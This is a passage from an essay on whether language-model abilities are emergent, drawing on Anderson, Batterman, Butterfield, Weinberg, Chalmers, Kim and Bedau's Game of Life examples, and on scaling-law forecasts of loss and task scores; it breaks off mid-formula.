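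The same model reproduces the series from ammonia to crystals, except that heat causes the reversals instead of tunnelling. To reverse, the magnet must pass through states where m is close to zero. At 0.9 Tc and with 1,000 spins, such a state is about 4,000 times less likely than one with m near 0.53, so the magnet will reverse now and then. With 10,000 spins, such a state is more than 10^35 times less likely.

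### What the infinite limit proves

Real magnets are finite, so it is odd that the standard theory of their transitions describes infinite ones. Anderson's essay supports two different reactions to this mismatch. He wrote that treating large systems in this way is "not only convenient but essential". But he also discussed the atomic nucleus, which can be shaped like a football or a plate. Three or four particles whirling around one another have no definite shape, and strictly speaking only an infinite collection does. Real nuclei show the energy patterns of a rotating football, but imperfectly, and Anderson concluded that a nucleus only approaches the behaviour of a large body.

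The philosopher Robert Batterman has developed the first reaction. *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman 2004) examines the relation between statistical mechanics and thermodynamics, the older theory of heat, which describes bulk matter without reference to atoms. Thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a singularity (a corner or jump in a curve). Statistical mechanics yields a singularity only in the limit of ever larger systems. At critical points, such as the magnet's Tc, this limit is not regular, meaning that the infinite system has a feature that no finite system in the sequence has. Batterman concluded that thermodynamics does not reduce to statistical mechanics at these points.

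Batterman also argues from explanation. Near their critical points, materials with quite different atoms behave in the same way, down to the exponents in the equations. Physicists call this universality and explain it with a method called the renormalization group. In a magnet, they might replace each small block of spins with a single spin that points the way the majority do, shrink the picture to its original scale, and repeat. The descriptions of many different materials grow more alike until they reach the same fixed point, a description that further steps do not change. At a critical fixed point the spins are correlated over unlimited distances, which requires an infinite system. Batterman (2009), in *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, therefore gave singularities a crucial role in understanding at least some emergent features. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), he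 made a similar case about shock waves and breaking droplets, and called the idealisations involved "explanatorily ineliminable".

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that phase transitions are both emergent and reducible. He counts behaviour as emergent if it is novel and robust compared with that of some other class of systems, such as the parts or smaller versions of the same system. By reduction he means deducing one theory from another, using definitions that link their vocabularies. One can deduce the perfectly sharp transition by first taking the limit of infinite system size, so the transition is both emergent and reducible. Butterfield thinks some people call it irreducible because it can't be deduced from a theory that considers only finite systems.

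He also argues that the infinite magnet isn't physically real, and that large finite magnets show a weaker form of the same behaviour. His mathematical example is a line that stays at −1, climbs steadily to +1 between x = −1/N and x = 1/N, and stays there. The line is unbroken for every finite N, but in the limit it jumps at x = 0. This looks mysterious if one considers only whether the line has a jump, but not if one considers its height, since for N = 1,000 it differs from the limiting line only where x is within a thousandth of zero. A magnet's response to an outside field has roughly this shape below Tc, and the slope steepens as the number of atoms increases.

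Batterman had at times gone further than claiming that physicists need the limit. Butterfield quotes him as writing in 2005 of "genuine physical discontinuities" in real systems, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that those systems contain a finite number of molecules. By 2010 Batterman had conceded that this was sloppy and that it was better to speak of a qualitative change, though he still defends a claim about explanation.

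Later work has narrowed that claim too. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, argues that the key to explaining universality need not involve infinite systems, even though the usual calculation refers to them. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, define when a finite system counts as large and describe the transitions in such systems as "incipient singularities". *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) uses an oscillator as a counterexample to the more general inference from a singular limit to emergence, because the oscillator can be completely explained in lower-level terms even though its mathematics has a singular limit.

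Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides make different comparisons. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* points out that the claim of reduction concerns thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, two theories of the same system, whereas the claim of emergence compares systems of many components with systems of few. A magnet's phase transition can therefore be derivable from the statistical mechanics of its atoms and still be unlike anything four atoms do.

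Butterfield seems right about what exists. The finite magnet at 1.1 Tc has a magnetisation of 3 × 10^(−11) rather than exactly zero, and its behaviour follows from the same sum over arrangements as that of a magnet with four spins. It is harder to say whether anyone could understand why iron and a boiling liquid behave alike without the infinite model, and Batterman may be right that nobody did. His argument would then show something about how physicists explain things, but not that the parts leave anything undetermined. Phase transitions are emergent on Butterfield's definition but not on Broad's, which requires that the behaviour be undeducible.

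### Weinberg's answer

Anderson's best-known opponent was the particle physicist Steven Weinberg. In a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, Weinberg answered other critics of reductionism, but his argument applies equally well to Anderson. He distinguished two doctrines. "Petty" reductionism holds that things behave as they do because of what they are made of. Weinberg did not think it was worth a fierce defence, since not every explanation works this way. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, explained Newton's without referring to what anything is made of. "Grand" reductionism holds that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, apart from initial conditions and historical accidents.

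Weinberg also distinguished reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research programme. He accepted that a weather forecaster may do better by thinking about cold fronts than about molecules, but argued that cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water, which in turn depend on chemistry and physics. He pictured every scientific principle as a dot on a chart, with arrows running to it from the principles that explain it. He claimed that the arrows all lead back to a common source.

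Weinberg accepted that phenomena such as life and mind emerge, and that people often find them more interesting than the motions of particles. But he insisted that the rules these phenomena obey "are not independent truths". He made a partial exception for consciousness. He expected science to one day explain all of a person's behaviour, including what the person says about his feelings, but did not see how anyone else could ever know what it feels like to be that person. Broad had made a similar point about the smell of ammonia.

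Most of this is compatible with the 1972 essay. Anderson accepted reduction, which Weinberg was defending, and Weinberg did not claim that physicists could carry out the construction. In a 2002 review of Weinberg's book *Facing Up*, Anderson said he agreed with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions. He disagreed about the shape of the chart. Anderson thought science was "more web than tree", because principles such as broken symmetry, irreversibility and adaptive evolution connect many sciences and don't necessarily depend on the details of the underlying fields. He therefore rejected Weinberg's statement that biology and economics have no freestanding principles.

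The two men may have meant different things by "freestanding". Broken symmetry occurs in magnets, crystals and superconductors, and would presumably occur in worlds with somewhat different particles. In that sense the principle does not depend on the particular laws of our world. But each magnet still has an explanation in terms of its own atoms, which was what Weinberg cared about, so the two claims are compatible.

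The dispute also involved money. Weinberg wanted Congress to fund the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and argued that the search for final laws has a special kind of value. Both men testified about the project, and Anderson disputed the claim that particle research had produced spin-offs such as magnetic resonance imaging. Congress cancelled the collider. Batterman's encyclopedia entry *Emergence in physics* (2009) traces the quarrel between particle and solid-state theorists back to the 1970s and reports a more radical idea that came out of it. Every theory in particle physics may be accurate only within a limited range, in which case the search for an ultimate theory may be a mistake. Weinberg's arrows would then have no final source, although they would still run in the direction he said.

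### Claims about knowledge and claims about nature

Anderson moved freely between describing the world and describing what scientists can do. His claims about nature are that heavier molecules invert more slowly, that large bodies settle into states with less symmetry than the laws governing them, and that this lower symmetry makes solids rigid. These claims are well supported and consistent with the view that the atoms and their arrangement determine what the whole does. Anderson never doubts in the essay that the whole supervenes on its particles.

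The thesis about construction is a claim about knowledge. Anderson described synthesis as "all but impossible" and gave two historical examples. Physicists took thirty years to explain superconductivity after they had the necessary fundamental laws, and nuclear physicists assumed for decades that every nucleus was a round ball. Better methods and computers could make construction easier and so weaken this thesis over time, but they would not change the facts about symmetry.

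Anderson seems to claim more in one passage, where he writes that deriving the shape of a nucleus from the fundamental laws with a computer would take two impossible steps: working out how an infinite collection of particles behaves, and applying the answer to a real nucleus. But Broad's archangel could skip the infinite case and calculate the energies of the real nucleus directly. They would fit the pattern of a slightly imperfect football, though he might lack a reason to describe them that way. This difficulty concerns which concepts to use, and does not imply that the laws leave the energies undetermined.

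Anderson's remark that each level needs "entirely new laws" has the same ambiguity. Broad could have written it to mean that nature has new laws at each level. Anderson accepted reductionism in full, so he must have meant that scientists need new laws to understand each level. He also called the study of large systems as fundamental as particle physics. That is a judgement about what deserves to be called fundamental, and evidence from the molecules or the history cannot settle it.

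Anderson was cautious about how far his argument extended. After discussing crystals, he suggested further steps toward life, such as DNA, which is regular like a crystal but carries information, and the regular rhythms of living things. He described part of this as piling "speculation on speculation", and said there might be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology and culture. He expected only one point to carry over, that taking a system apart is much easier than building it up from its laws. Someone who applies "more is different" to language models can borrow that expectation, but his theory of broken symmetry covers only matter, so it doesn't settle whether making a model larger resembles cooling a magnet.

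## Strong emergence: could an ability be underivable even in principle?

Anderson thought that physicists could rarely work out how a large system behaves from its laws, but he still thought the laws determined that behaviour. Some philosophers go further and claim that certain phenomena are strongly emergent, meaning that even a reasoner with no human limits could not derive them. If GPT-3's ability to add were strongly emergent, someone who knew all its weights and had unlimited time to calculate still could not work out that it can add.

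### Chalmers's definition

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent relative to a low-level domain when truths about the phenomenon "are not deducible even in principle" from truths in that domain. He calls it weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected given the low-level principles. His example of weak emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a few simple rules. Someone who reads the rules may not expect patterns that move across the grid, but can produce them by applying the rules for long enough.

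If a phenomenon is strongly emergent, it does not follow from the laws of physics together with all the facts about particles and fields, so nature must contain further fundamental laws. Weak emergence does not require further laws.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He calls a system conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. He gives two reasons to think that physical facts do not imply facts about consciousness. A colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems possible to imagine, without contradiction, a world physically identical to ours that contains no conscious experience.

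Chalmers still thinks that consciousness depends on the brain. If someone duplicated a person's brain state, the duplicate would have the same experiences, but only because a law of nature connects brain states to experiences. Philosophers distinguish two strengths of supervenience. High-level facts supervene *logically* on low-level facts if it would be contradictory for the high-level facts to differ while the low-level facts stayed the same. For example, two screens with the same pixels must show the same picture. High-level facts supervene only *naturally* if the laws of our world rule out such a difference but a world with other laws could contain it. Chalmers thinks that chemistry, biology and economics supervene logically on the physical facts, apart from whatever they owe to consciousness, but that consciousness supervenes only naturally, through laws like the trans-ordinal laws that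 Broad proposed.

Jaegwon Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, questions whether Broad's own version is coherent. Broad's archangel can deduce everything the base logically implies, so if he cannot deduce a property, the base does not imply it. But Broad also held that the parts "completely determined" the property. Kim takes him to mean that the lower-level facts and laws determine it by themselves, in which case the base both implies the property and does not. Chalmers avoids the contradiction by counting the connecting laws as part of what determines the property, while leaving them out of the premises for the deduction. Broad may have meant the same, since his trans-ordinal laws would serve as the connecting laws.

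Chalmers also considers a kind of emergence in behaviour, in which special laws would take over whenever atoms formed certain configurations. Someone who knew only the laws of atoms and their starting positions might then predict their later movements wrongly, though someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could presumably still work out where all the molecules were. Chalmers finds this coherent but knows of no compelling example. He suggests that quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find one, because on some interpretations a measurement changes a system in a way that the usual equation does not describe.

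### New causal powers and Kim's exclusion argument

Many philosophers define strong emergence by the causal powers of emergent properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong emergentists usually hold that these powers are fundamentally new and that the properties' physical bases lack them. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) treats strong emergence as incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything science studies depends completely on physical things and events.

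A feeling that had no effects could be strongly emergent under Chalmers's definition but not under the definition in terms of powers, because it would have no new powers. The powers definition seems more relevant to an ability, since an ability is a matter of what a system does.

Jaegwon Kim's *Emergence* (2006) sets out the best-known argument against new powers, usually called the exclusion argument. The argument applies to any emergent property.

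1. Suppose that a pain causes a feeling of fear, and that both are emergent. Each then has a neural base. Call the base of the pain P and the base of the fear P*.
2. Whenever P* occurs, the fear occurs too, whatever happened beforehand. So the pain can cause the fear only by causing P*. (People relieve pain in a similar way, by taking a drug that acts on its neural base.)
3. The pain therefore has to cause a physical event. Philosophers call this downward causation.
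4. But the pain has a base of its own. P is sufficient for the pain, and the pain is sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*.
5. P therefore qualifies as a cause of P*, and the pain seems to have nothing left to do. If the pain is a cause as well, P* has two sufficient causes, like a target that two independently thrown rocks hit at the same moment. The same would be true of every effect of every emergent property.

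One might reply that P causes the pain, which then causes P*. Kim rejects this because the relation between an emergent property and its base is not supposed to be causal, as Lloyd Morgan had already insisted. Kim also thinks that two causes for every effect would be implausible, and of little use to emergentists, who wanted emergent properties to contribute something new.

Most versions of the argument assume that physics is causally closed, meaning that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Strong emergentists can reject this premise, and Vintiadis's *Emergence* names Tim Crane, Robin Hendry and E. J. Lowe as philosophers who have. An emergentist who rejects it can accept that P is always followed by P*, but say that this happens only because P gives rise to the pain and the pain has a power of its own. Someone who applied the ordinary laws of physics to P without knowing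 the law that links P to pain would then predict the wrong result. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong avoid the argument by denying the second step's assumption that an emergent state and its base must occur together. On their account, the parts of a system cause the emergent state over time.

Physicists have not proved that physics is closed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, basic equations such as Schrödinger's can take any force or energy as an input, so they are consistent with a force that acts only in highly organised matter. McLaughlin grants this, but says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" that such forces exist. Kim's argument shows that anyone who believes in emergent powers must expect some particles to move differently than the ordinary laws of physics predict, but because closure is unproven, it does not refute strong emergence.

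### Deriving an ability from the weights

Such departures are easier to look for in a language model than in a brain, because people designed the arithmetic that the model performs. There is a simple argument that no ability of a language model is strongly emergent relative to its weights and that arithmetic. The premises are that a fixed procedure computes the model's output from its weights, the prompt and the random seed, and that an ability is a fact about outputs under a scoring rule. If both are true, a computer with unlimited time and memory could derive the ability.

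Someone with enough time could derive GPT-3's score on three-digit addition using only the rules of arithmetic, without an additional law about large networks. They would work through the model's arithmetic for each of the 2,000 test problems, compare its answers with the correct sums, and arrive at a score of about 80 per cent. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 350 billion operations, for each token. A person who did one operation a second would need about 11,000 years per token. OpenAI's computers went through the same steps when the researchers tested the model.

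Jaegwon Kim's account of reduction supports counting this as a derivation. To reduce a property, in his view, one defines it by its causes and effects and then finds a lower-level state that fits the definition. Suppose "pain" means a state that results from tissue damage and leads to avoidance. If neuroscientists find that a certain brain state has these causes and effects, they can deduce that anyone in that state is in pain. The definition adds no new fact about pain to the premises, because "definitions come free in proofs".

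Kim doubted that this works for pain, since the definition leaves out how pain feels. It works much better for addition. If the ability to add means that the model usually gives the right sum when asked, then weights that produce the right sums fit the definition, and nothing more needs explaining to show that the model can add.

An ability is supposed to cover questions nobody has asked as well as the 2,000 on a test. Including them makes the calculation longer but still possible in principle. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are around 10^9,600 possible prompts. That number is finite, though far too large for any real computer to work through.

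Others have reached the same conclusion about neural networks. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Daria Kim (2024) argues that a network's capacity to make predictions is weakly emergent, because it is fully determined by the network's numbers and the rules by which they interact. She writes that the term "black box" describes how little anyone understands of what those numbers mean, and does not imply that the computer departs from its instructions. Chalmers listed neural networks among the standard examples of emergence in a note he wrote as a graduate student in 1990 and attached to his 2002 paper. He wrote that in all these examples the high-level properties can be deduced from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty". The networks of 1990 were tiny by current standards, but the argument does not depend on their size.

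### Random draws and rounding errors

One objection to the first premise is that models choose their tokens at random. In most cases the randomness comes from a seed, and someone who has the seed can reproduce every choice. Daria Kim notes that some systems instead take their random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, which may make it impossible to repeat a run exactly.

The calculator could still derive the probability of each answer. If GPT-3 had an 80 per cent chance of getting each of the 2,000 sums right, the calculator would expect a score of 80 per cent, give or take about one percentage point. It could not predict which sums the model would get wrong in a particular run, but this uncertainty comes from the source of the noise and would be just as great for a small model that cannot add. Jaegwon Kim allows that there could be a kind of emergence in which the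 base fixes only the chance of the emergent property. In a language model, however, the calculator can work out that chance from the weights.

Rounding causes a different problem. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001. Computer chips that do many operations at once may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, so the same model can give different responses to the same prompt. A complete derivation must therefore include the order of the operations and the rounding rules. These are low-level facts about the machine, so they belong in the base.

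Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10^(−10) affected a network as much as replacing all its starting weights with new random ones. This sensitivity makes the result of training very hard to predict from approximate starting weights, but it wouldn't prevent someone who knew the exact weights from calculating the result. The experiment also concerns training, and someone deriving GPT-3's ability to add can start from the finished weights.

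### Scores that depend on people

The second premise mentions a scoring rule, and scoring rules often depend on facts outside the model. A calculator might derive from the weights that a model will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but nothing in the weights makes this answer correct. In this sense nobody can deduce the model's score from its weights alone.

This does not make the score strongly emergent. A strongly emergent phenomenon is fixed by its base, at least by law, although nobody can deduce it from that base. The score does not supervene on the weights, because if Australia moved its capital, the score would fall while the weights stayed the same. Once the base includes the answer key, the calculator can deduce the score.

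The meanings of words do not create a gap either. Jaegwon Kim discusses a similar worry, that logic alone does not let us deduce that Lake Michigan is full of water from the fact that it is full of H2O. He solves this by spelling out what people mean by "water", roughly the local liquid that is transparent, quenches thirst and dissolves sugar. Physics can show that H2O is that liquid, which completes the deduction. A calculator could do the same for "correct sum", given what the digits mean.

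A subtler problem is that, for any consistent set of axioms a computer could list, some truths of arithmetic have no proof. A calculator who relied on one such set might never be able to tell whether a model's answer to a hard mathematical question was right. Kim considers this difficulty for Broad's archangel and assumes that he knows every mathematical truth. Even without that assumption, the calculator would be just as unable to check the answer if a person had given it, so the problem has nothing to do with the model.

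A harder case is a test in which people grade poems by how the poems make them feel. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, the calculator could not deduce those feelings from physical facts. It could still deduce the marks the graders write down, unless their feelings have the kind of physical effects that Kim's argument is about. In either case, the strongly emergent thing would be in the graders, whether or not a language model wrote the poems.

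### Whether a conscious model would be an exception

Suppose a language model is conscious. If Chalmers is right, nobody could deduce this from the model's weights or the physics of the chips, so its consciousness would be strongly emergent. But Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and consciousness would be a quality. A second model with the same weights but no consciousness would give the same answers and so get the same score on every test.

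Consciousness could affect the score only by changing the results of the arithmetic. The model's behaviour would then be emergent too, and the computer would sometimes produce numbers that differ from those its program specifies. Whether language models are conscious is a real question, but researchers cannot answer it by showing that a test score jumps.

### A unit in a large network

Broad's definition of emergence gives the same result as Chalmers's. Broad allowed the behaviour of a whole to be deduced from studying its parts in isolation or "in other wholes" of a different kind. So one may study a language model's units in small networks and then try to deduce what a large network will do.

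A network with two units shows how such a deduction works. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The inputs x and y are each 0 or 1. The first unit has a weight of 1 for each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if x and y are both 1. The second unit has a weight of 1 for x, 1 for y, and −2 for the first unit's output, with a threshold of 0.5. It outputs 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1. If both are 1, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it outputs 0.

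The outputs of the two units, read together, give the sum of x and y in binary, where "10" stands for two. Neither unit can add on its own, but anyone who knows the rule for a single unit and how the two are connected can deduce that the pair can add.

The units in GPT-3 follow smoother rules than these, and the model also contains other operations. But the formulas are known, because the people who build language models write them into the program. Given the same inputs and weights, a unit gives the same output in a small network as in a large one, apart from rounding. Chemists in 1925 had no comparable law for compounds.

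Some emergentists hold that the parts of a system have powers that stay hidden until the parts belong to the right kind of whole. Sydney Shoemaker calls these powers "micro-latent". Nobody can rule them out for particles by logic alone, because the laws of particles are learned by observation. A language model's arithmetic cannot contain such powers, because the formula for each unit already gives an output for every possible input.

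### Why the smaller models do not help

Wei and colleagues based their definition on a different failure, the failure to extrapolate from smaller models. This differs from the failed deduction Broad had in mind because he was concerned with deducing the properties of a whole, such as silver chloride, from those of its parts, such as silver, and a 13-billion-parameter model is not a part of a 175-billion-parameter one.

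Jaegwon Kim argues that a property can emerge from a base only if it supervenes on that base. Otherwise there would be no reason to say that it emerged from that base rather than from something else. The abilities of a large model do not supervene on the scores of small ones, so on this view they do not emerge from those scores. Many truths cannot be deduced from certain other truths, yet do not emerge from them. In one of Kim's examples, nobody can deduce the composition of the moon's surface from facts about neurotransmitters in the human brain.

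Small models provide evidence about large ones, but even C. D. Broad's archangel, a being with unlimited mathematical skill, could not deduce GPT-3's addition score from the scores of its smaller versions. He would need the large model's weights to work it out, but no new law of nature.

### The best case for strong emergence

No philosopher seems to have argued that a language model's test scores are strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. Havlík comes closest, writing that the large-scale behaviour of neural networks "cannot be analytically derived" from the activity of their units, but he also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. Wilson finds that most existing arguments for strong emergence fail, including those about complex systems in general. Her one exception is an argument about free will, which concerns the choices people seem to make.

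A defender of strong emergence could point out that a computer is a physical object. The first premise of the derivability argument describes an ideal machine that follows its program, but real chips do this only if the matter in them behaves as engineers expect. If highly organised matter can acquire new powers, perhaps the chips that run a very large model acquire some. This idea is coherent, and one could test it by recalculating parts of the model's arithmetic on other machines. The defender would have to find errors that occur in large models but not in small ones, and that improve the answers. Engineers do find faulty chips, but there is no sign of faults that give a model an ability such as addition.

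Another approach would adapt an argument by David Yates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Yates holds that the bent shape of a water molecule gives the molecule a fundamental power, even though the positions of the atoms completely determine the shape. A similar argument might apply to the circular arrangement of digits that researchers have found inside some models. But a calculator who knew the weights could derive both the arrangement and its effects. At most, this approach would show that the arrangement is real and has causal effects, which weak emergentists can also accept.

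The most promising strategy is to reject the second premise. People who say a child can add may mean that the child understands addition, not only that the child writes down the right digits. If understanding involves conscious experience, or anything else that no list of inputs and outputs can define, then Kim's method of reduction does not apply to it, and nobody may be able to derive it from a model's weights. Understanding would then be a candidate for strong emergence, but the model's test score would not, because the calculator could still derive every answer the model gives. A rise from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition would not be evidence that such understanding had appeared, since the same weights would produce the same rise without it.

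## Weak emergence as surprise: abilities found only by running the model

A calculator could deduce GPT-3's addition score from its weights, but this would amount to giving the model the test. This is close to what philosophers call weak emergence, though they define it in different ways. Chalmers defines it by what people expect, while Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, defines it by what kind of derivation exists. (Jessica Wilson uses the term for something else, a higher-level feature that is real and distinct even though the base fully determines it.)

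### Unexpected consequences

In his 1990 note, Chalmers looked for a definition of emergence that would fit the usual examples. He called emergence "a psychological property" because he thought it depends partly on whether a property interests an observer and how hard the observer finds it to deduce. He rejected the idea that a property is emergent whenever a whole has it and its parts do not, because file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of such properties.

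Chalmers included neural networks among those examples, but he was doubtful about programs in COBOL, a language for business software. Such a program can do complicated things only because programmers have arranged its instructions in a complicated way. In a network, simple units combined in simple ways produce interesting behaviour, which feels like getting "something for nothing". Chalmers also allowed a broader kind of emergence, in which a system has an interesting property that its designers did not aim for. His example is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although nobody wrote that number into it.

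Language models share features with both the networks and the COBOL programs. Their developers specify simple units and write no rules for addition. But the trained weights are intricately arranged and the training text contains much human knowledge, so a model's abilities don't come from the simple units alone. According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence and ask for stronger evidence of it than they do for structure that arises from simple parts following local rules.

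Under the broader definition, whether an ability is emergent depends on the developers' goals. If a company trains a model on sums so that it will pass an arithmetic test, the model's ability to add is not emergent, because the company intended it. The same ability would be emergent in another company's model if it acquired the ability as a by-product of predicting text.

### Derivable only by simulation

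Bedau's (1997) definition in *Weak Emergence*, which does not mention surprise, applies to systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from this rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. The external conditions are the starting state and any random events or outside influences.

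Some outcomes can be calculated with a shortcut instead of a simulation. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), in which Bedau developed his account, has an example called Spreading Life. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if at least one of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell therefore grows into a square, with (2t + 1)² living cells after t steps. The formula gives 4,004,001 living cells after 1,000 steps without simulating each step, so the size of the square is not weakly emergent.

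The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life uses the same grid with a different rule:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

One pattern of five living cells, the glider, changes like this (# is a living cell):

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
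.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one cell to the right. Chalmers counts this sort of moving pattern as weakly emergent. But anyone who has checked the four steps can infer that a glider alone on the grid will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally after 4,000 steps. Its position can be worked out without simulating every step, so that position is not weakly emergent on Bedau's definition.

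Bedau's main example is the R-pentomino, which also starts with five living cells:

```
.##
##.
.#.
```

Over the first four steps, the number of living cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and then 8. After 100 steps the pattern includes five stable 2 × 2 blocks, a glider and some clusters that are still changing. After 150 steps there are two gliders, but only three blocks. Some patterns in the Game of Life grow forever, and the only known way to tell whether this is one of them is to run it. When run, it stops growing after 1,103 steps, with its debris in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

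Bedau insists that the need for simulation is objective. It depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, so a being who could calculate far faster than any person would still have to go through the 1,103 steps.

Bedau admits that he knows no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever settle down, because patterns can work together as a general-purpose computer. This rules out a shortcut that works for all patterns, but the R-pentomino might still have one. Bedau still thinks there is good empirical support for the claim that it has none, presumably because nobody has found one.

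### Applying the two accounts to a language model

GPT-3's addition score is weakly emergent relative to its weights on Chalmers's account, because nobody would expect it from looking at those 175 billion numbers. It is probably weakly emergent on Bedau's account too, because the only known way to get the score is to run the model on the problems. But there may be a shortcut, since someone who found a complete mechanism for addition in the weights could infer, without working through each sum, that the model adds correctly, much as one can infer a glider's path. Researchers have found that some models arrange digits in a circle, which is a step toward such a mechanism but falls well short of a full derivation.

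The same reasoning applies to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which scored below 1 per cent. Someone had to run it too to learn that it could not add. Bedau expects weak emergence to be the rule in complex systems, and on his account a model's failures can be as emergent as its successes. His definition therefore does not single out the abilities that appear abruptly with scale.

If the base is instead the training data, the algorithm and the random seed, Bedau's definition fits even better. Training is a long series of small adjustments, each of which depends on the last, like the steps of the Game of Life. The only known way to find out exactly which weights will result is to run it. Under Chalmers's account, whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the observer. Someone who hears that a program learns only to predict the next token may be surprised that it can add,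 while someone else may reason that it must add to predict what follows "556 plus 497 is".

Smaller models fit poorly as the base in Bedau's definition, because no rule turns a small model's state into a large one's. They can serve as the base in Chalmers's definition if a trend among small models counts as a low-level principle. Emergence then means that the large model's score is unexpected given the small models' scores, which is nearly the 2022 definition.

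### Whether scaling laws are a shortcut for loss

If someone finds a shortcut for predicting a property, the property was never weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Scaling laws look like shortcuts for predicting loss. In *Predict before you train* (2026), which concerns a model of particle-physics data rather than language, researchers fitted a law to models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five more with up to 113 times that amount. The law predicted the loss of all five to within 1 per cent. This might suggest that loss is not weakly emergent, and that only scores without such a law are.

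Bedau's own examples count against this conclusion. In 3-3 Life, a variant of the Game of Life, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, and every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few stable or blinking remnants. After watching enough runs, anyone can predict that the next pattern will not grow forever. But Bedau still counts this lack of growth as weakly emergent, because people learned of it by watching runs, and he accepts only exact inferences from the rule and the starting state as derivations.

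Scaling laws also depend on observing runs, because developers fit the constants to models they have already trained rather than deducing them from the training text and the algorithm. So loss may still be weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, even when a scaling law predicts it. A looser standard would accept any reliable prediction that takes much less compute than the full run. By that standard, loss is not weakly emergent, but some task scores may be. This standard is also more useful to developers, who want a correct forecast and have no reason to care whether it was deduced.

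Even predicting loss from small models takes many training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm adjusts the weights at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible, and a forecaster who stopped there might have concluded that loss was unpredictable. With 64 combinations there was a clear but imprecise law, and only with 256 was it accurate.

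### How well researchers can forecast task scores

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was an early attempt to predict task scores directly from training compute. Other researchers, including Snell and colleagues in 2024, related task scores to loss instead. One can then predict a large model's loss from its scale, and its score from that loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a common version of this method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task score, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Earlier work gives some support to the first assumption, having found that models trained on the same data have equal ability when they have equal loss. The assumption holds much less well across different kinds of model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from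 six families on six hard reasoning tests. The ranking by loss on ordinary web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by test score, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. Only the last pattern resembles a capability jump, so an unpredictable score is not necessarily an emergent ability in the 2022 sense.

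The pattern can also depend on the details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but improved smoothly in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in several ways, including the model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues note that their data came from only two projects, and that better methods might remove some of the irregularity. The 39 per cent therefore describes one set of tasks and the forecasting practice of the time, not necessarily a permanent limit.

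The 2022 definition emphasises cases in which small models score close to zero, leaving no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address these cases in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. They also let a stronger model influence each choice of token. Small models that cannot solve a problem alone can often solve it with enough help, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases.

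The researchers then fitted a single formula to scale and hints together. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = a·C + b·H + c

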